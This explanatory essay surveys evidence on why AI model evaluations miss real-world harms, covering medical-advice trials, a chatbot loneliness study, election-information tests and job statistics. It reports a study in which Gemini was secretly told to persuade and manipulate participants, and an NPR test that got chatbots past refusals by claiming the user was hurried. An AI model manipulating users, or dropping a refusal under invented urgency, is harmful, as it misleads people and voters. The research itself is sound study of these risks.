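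Ten interviews with people at organisations that develop models help explain why evaluations go unreported. One interviewee from a for-profit company said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies don't report their environmental impact because they don't want to look bad. Ten people can't represent the industry, but these admissions go against the speakers' own interests, and they describe the conflict of interest that arises when developers judge their own products. A company can act on that conflict without falsifying anything, by not running a study or not publishing it.

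The conflict doesn't affect every topic equally. Sensitive content, such as hate speech, received the most consistent attention, which interviewees attributed partly to fear for the company's reputation. A screenshot of a chatbot's racist answer can embarrass a company. A user's gradual loss of confidence in their own judgement wouldn't show up in a screenshot, so a company that doesn't measure it runs little risk of embarrassment. If the interviewees are right, developers have the weakest motive to study the effects that only a study would reveal.

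Third parties can make up for some of this, but they tend to examine the best-known models. They also can't discover facts that only the developer knows, such as how much computing power it used, or how many people labelled its data and in which countries. Reuel and colleagues recommend funding for independent evaluators, access for researchers, standard templates for reporting, and legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith.

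Their study can't show whether the context gap has closed, because they deliberately left out effects on people and society. They kept to easier topics, which developers can often assess without knowing how anyone will use the model. A company that won't publish a bias score is unlikely to volunteer a year-long study of lonely users, which would cost far more and might look worse.

Regulation might change that, as the first interviewee implied, but its effect depends on what regulators ask for. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, for instance, uses benchmarks to identify models that pose systemic risks, and a developer can run a benchmark without involving any users.

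## What do studies of people using assistants show that model tests miss?

Developers who rely on benchmarks assume that a good score predicts good results when people use the model. Several research teams have tested this assumption by measuring both scores and results.

### Medical advice with a patient involved

The most direct comparison comes from a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), which gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios, such as one about a persistent headache. Participants named conditions that might explain the symptoms and chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control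 group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines or trusted websites.

The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models. In a further test, GPT-4o played the patient and asked the models for help.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

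People in the control group, who used their usual sources, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who used a model, even though the models could nearly always name one on their own. The groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

The transcripts show where the models' knowledge failed to reach participants. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. Participants then had trouble recognising a good suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 38.7% of the conditions in participants' final answers were correct. People would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random. A developer might fix much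 of this by making the model ask more questions and give clearer recommendations, without teaching it any more medicine.

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. The exam scores were higher than the users' scores in 56 of 60 comparisons, and some were above 80% where users scored below 20%. So although a low exam score is a good reason to reject a model, a high one doesn't show that patients will benefit.

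One model test did predict the outcome well. On its own, Llama 3 chose the right level of care 48.8% of the time, and people using it did not do significantly worse.

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so the results don't show how well today's assistants advise patients. Patients may get better questions from newer models. Participants were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them more fully or less clearly. But a higher exam score alone wouldn't show that a newer model had solved the problem, because the models in the study could already answer most of the questions correctly.

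### A month of daily conversations

Unlike a medical decision, which takes minutes, emotional dependence develops slowly. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

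The team also used automated classifiers to score the chatbot's messages, and the text version scored best. About 47% of its messages showed empathy, compared with 43% for the expressive voice and 29% for the neutral one. It also reminded users of the value of human company most often, and it overlooked a user's discomfort in 3% of messages, compared with 14% for the expressive voice. An evaluator who read only the messages would therefore have ranked text first, but after allowing for time spent, people who used text ended the month lonelier and more dependent than those who used either voice.

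The differences were tiny, though, at 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point loneliness scale and 0.07 to 0.11 on a five-point dependence scale, and they faded among heavier users. Controlling for time spent may also distort the comparison, because the voices led people to talk for longer. These results are too weak a basis for choosing a product, but they are a good reason not to treat kind messages as evidence that users are doing well.

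Fang and colleagues found that people who used the chatbot for longer each day ended the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. They randomised the type of chatbot but not the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more. The analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Since everyone in the trial used a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

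### Measuring manipulation

"The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants" found no adequate test for manipulation. Google DeepMind has since developed one, with Weidinger among the senior authors. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. Some then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option, while others read cards that favoured one. Everyone then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment for a donation or a trial of the supplement.

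For about half of the people who talked to the model, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the policy experiments, an automated judge found such tactics in 30.3% of replies with this instruction and 8.8% without it. But the two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, and both were more persuasive than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while maligning other groups was associated with more. The instruction did affect beliefs somewhat in the finance and health experiments.

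Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative tactics a model used did not consistently predict its effect on people, so counting them before release is not a reliable test of that effect. Results also varied with the setting. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore could not rely on tests with American voters to predict the effect on Indian investors.

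The method fills only part of the gap. It counts everyone whose view moved in the intended direction, so it still can't distinguish manipulation from fair persuasion. The model also had a hidden goal in every conversation, so the experiments show what it might do for a dishonest operator rather than what an ordinary assistant does to its users. They also reveal little about the manipulation of groups, because each participant talked to the model alone.

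### Harms that no single reply contains

Most safety tests score one reply to one prompt. Critics argue that some harms build up over many replies that each look acceptable. A manager may not notice a slight bias in an assistant's assessment of one job applicant, but a year of such advice could change whom the company hires.

Other faults appear only when the user keeps asking. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were recommending candidates before the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), NPR's testers posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York and asked five chatbots for recommendations. All five refused at first, so they would have got full marks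 on a test that scored only the first reply. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying the user was in a hurry. After two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative, though none gave one to the independent.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) automates longer conversations, with Gemini 1.5 Pro playing the user in 960 five-turn exchanges with each of four models. The researchers looked for human-like behaviour in the replies and found that some behaviours, such as expressing desires, sometimes emerged only after a few turns. They also validated the method in an experiment with people, which is a promising way to make automated tests more useful.

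We can infer little about the effects of a year of daily use from five turns of conversation, and the evidence does not yet fully support the argument about harms that build up slowly. Participants in the four-week ChatGPT trial changed very little on average, but they used it for only about five minutes a day, so their results can't settle what happens to someone who talks to an AI companion for hours.

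### Can simulated users replace people?

Simulated users cost far less than real ones, and no one gets hurt if the assistant behaves badly, but the medical study is a strong reason not to rely on them. The simulated patients scored too high and failed to show which scenarios would cause trouble. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated patients for each of the 30 pairings of model and scenario. In 26 pairings, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten got it wrong, whereas real people varied much more. The simulated scores for naming relevant conditions had no relationship with the real ones.

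One reason model tests miss problems may be that simulated users are easier to help than real people. Real patients, for example, often leave out an important symptom. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users often write overly long and polite messages, although giving them detailed profiles of a user's knowledge and writing style helps.

Developers also can't correct for the difference between simulated and real users by marking down every result, because they can't tell from a simulation alone whether it makes an assistant look better or worse than it is. Simulated patients made the medical assistants look better. Simulated participants made Gemini look worse in the manipulation study, where Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in simulated conversations than in conversations with people.

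Simulated users are more useful for finding out what a model might say than for predicting how people will respond. A developer can run thousands of simulated conversations, find the worrying ones, and study the same situations with people. If a situation is too dangerous to test with people, simulation may provide the only evidence available before release.

### When the product differs from the model

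NPR also covered a much larger test of election answers by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which asked seven AI products common voter questions in the exact wording of popular Google searches. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers to these questions were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. For questions asked in both English and Spanish, the products gave a refusal, an error message or no answer 32% of the time in Spanish and 14% in English.

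Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the testers had done part of their work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Programmers use this interface to build Claude into their own products, and it can lack instructions and tools that Anthropic adds to its public website. According to Bot Mutiny, the testers replied that they had tried both the interface and the website and that Claude's answers were comparable.

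The same dispute had come up over an earlier election test. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes how companies blamed poor results on the use of developer interfaces, and how Anthropic said its safeguards would reach its own chatbot first. The objection is partly fair, because testing the model alone can't show what the website's extra instructions do. But safeguards on Anthropic's website don't protect people who use products that other companies build through the interface.

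If the testers' comparison is right, their test through the developer interface predicted the public product's behaviour well. Voting rules also suit this kind of testing, because an incorrect registration deadline is an error whoever reads it. Evaluators can tell that the answer needs fixing without a user study, but they would need one to learn whether anybody missed the deadline.

Even a test of outputs can measure the wrong thing. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave two Claude models more than 600 election prompts and counted how often they searched the web. The models searched 92% and 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were "consistently routed to up-to-date information". But counting searches doesn't measure whether the answers were current, since a model can search the web and still report an old deadline.

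OpenAI objected to NPR's candidate test, saying that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. Checking such a claim requires the company's own records. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) draws on 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, and elections or voting in general made up 0.51%.

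That week was in September, however, and by Election Day the share about elections or voting had passed 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people still wanted information, but requests for help deciding were much more likely in lower-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Evaluators could use such records to choose realistic tests if companies publish the records before the election.

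### Missing jobs

Experiments on individuals can't show what assistants do to an economy, so economists look for the effect in employment statistics. One attempt came in November 2026 from two American organisations, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the organisations point to AI as a possible cause.

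The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that white-collar employment would otherwise have kept growing along its pre-pandemic trend. But interest rates rose, and many technology companies had hired more people during the pandemic than they later needed. The fall also began less than six months after ChatGPT's release, when few employers had had time to reorganise around it. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* also warns that standard data can struggle to capture work that emerges from new technologies, so official statistics may undercount the jobs that AI creates.

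A better method is to compare workers whose jobs are more and less exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that employment among the most exposed new graduates initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a white paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations using records of what people do with Claude. It found no detectable effect on employment, but real wage growth declined by 6.7% in the most exposed occupations after 2023. This effect was largest for the lowest earners and not significant for top earners.

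Both could be right about employment, because a drop in graduate hiring may barely change the total number of people in an occupation. But wage losses concentrated among low earners are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly threatens white-collar work. Comparing occupations could also misattribute damage to AI if exposed occupations suffered after 2022 for an unrelated reason, such as a slump in the technology industry.

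Even a reliable estimate would cover AI as a whole, so a developer couldn't tell from it how many of the missing jobs were due to its own assistant, or whether releasing the next version would make things worse.
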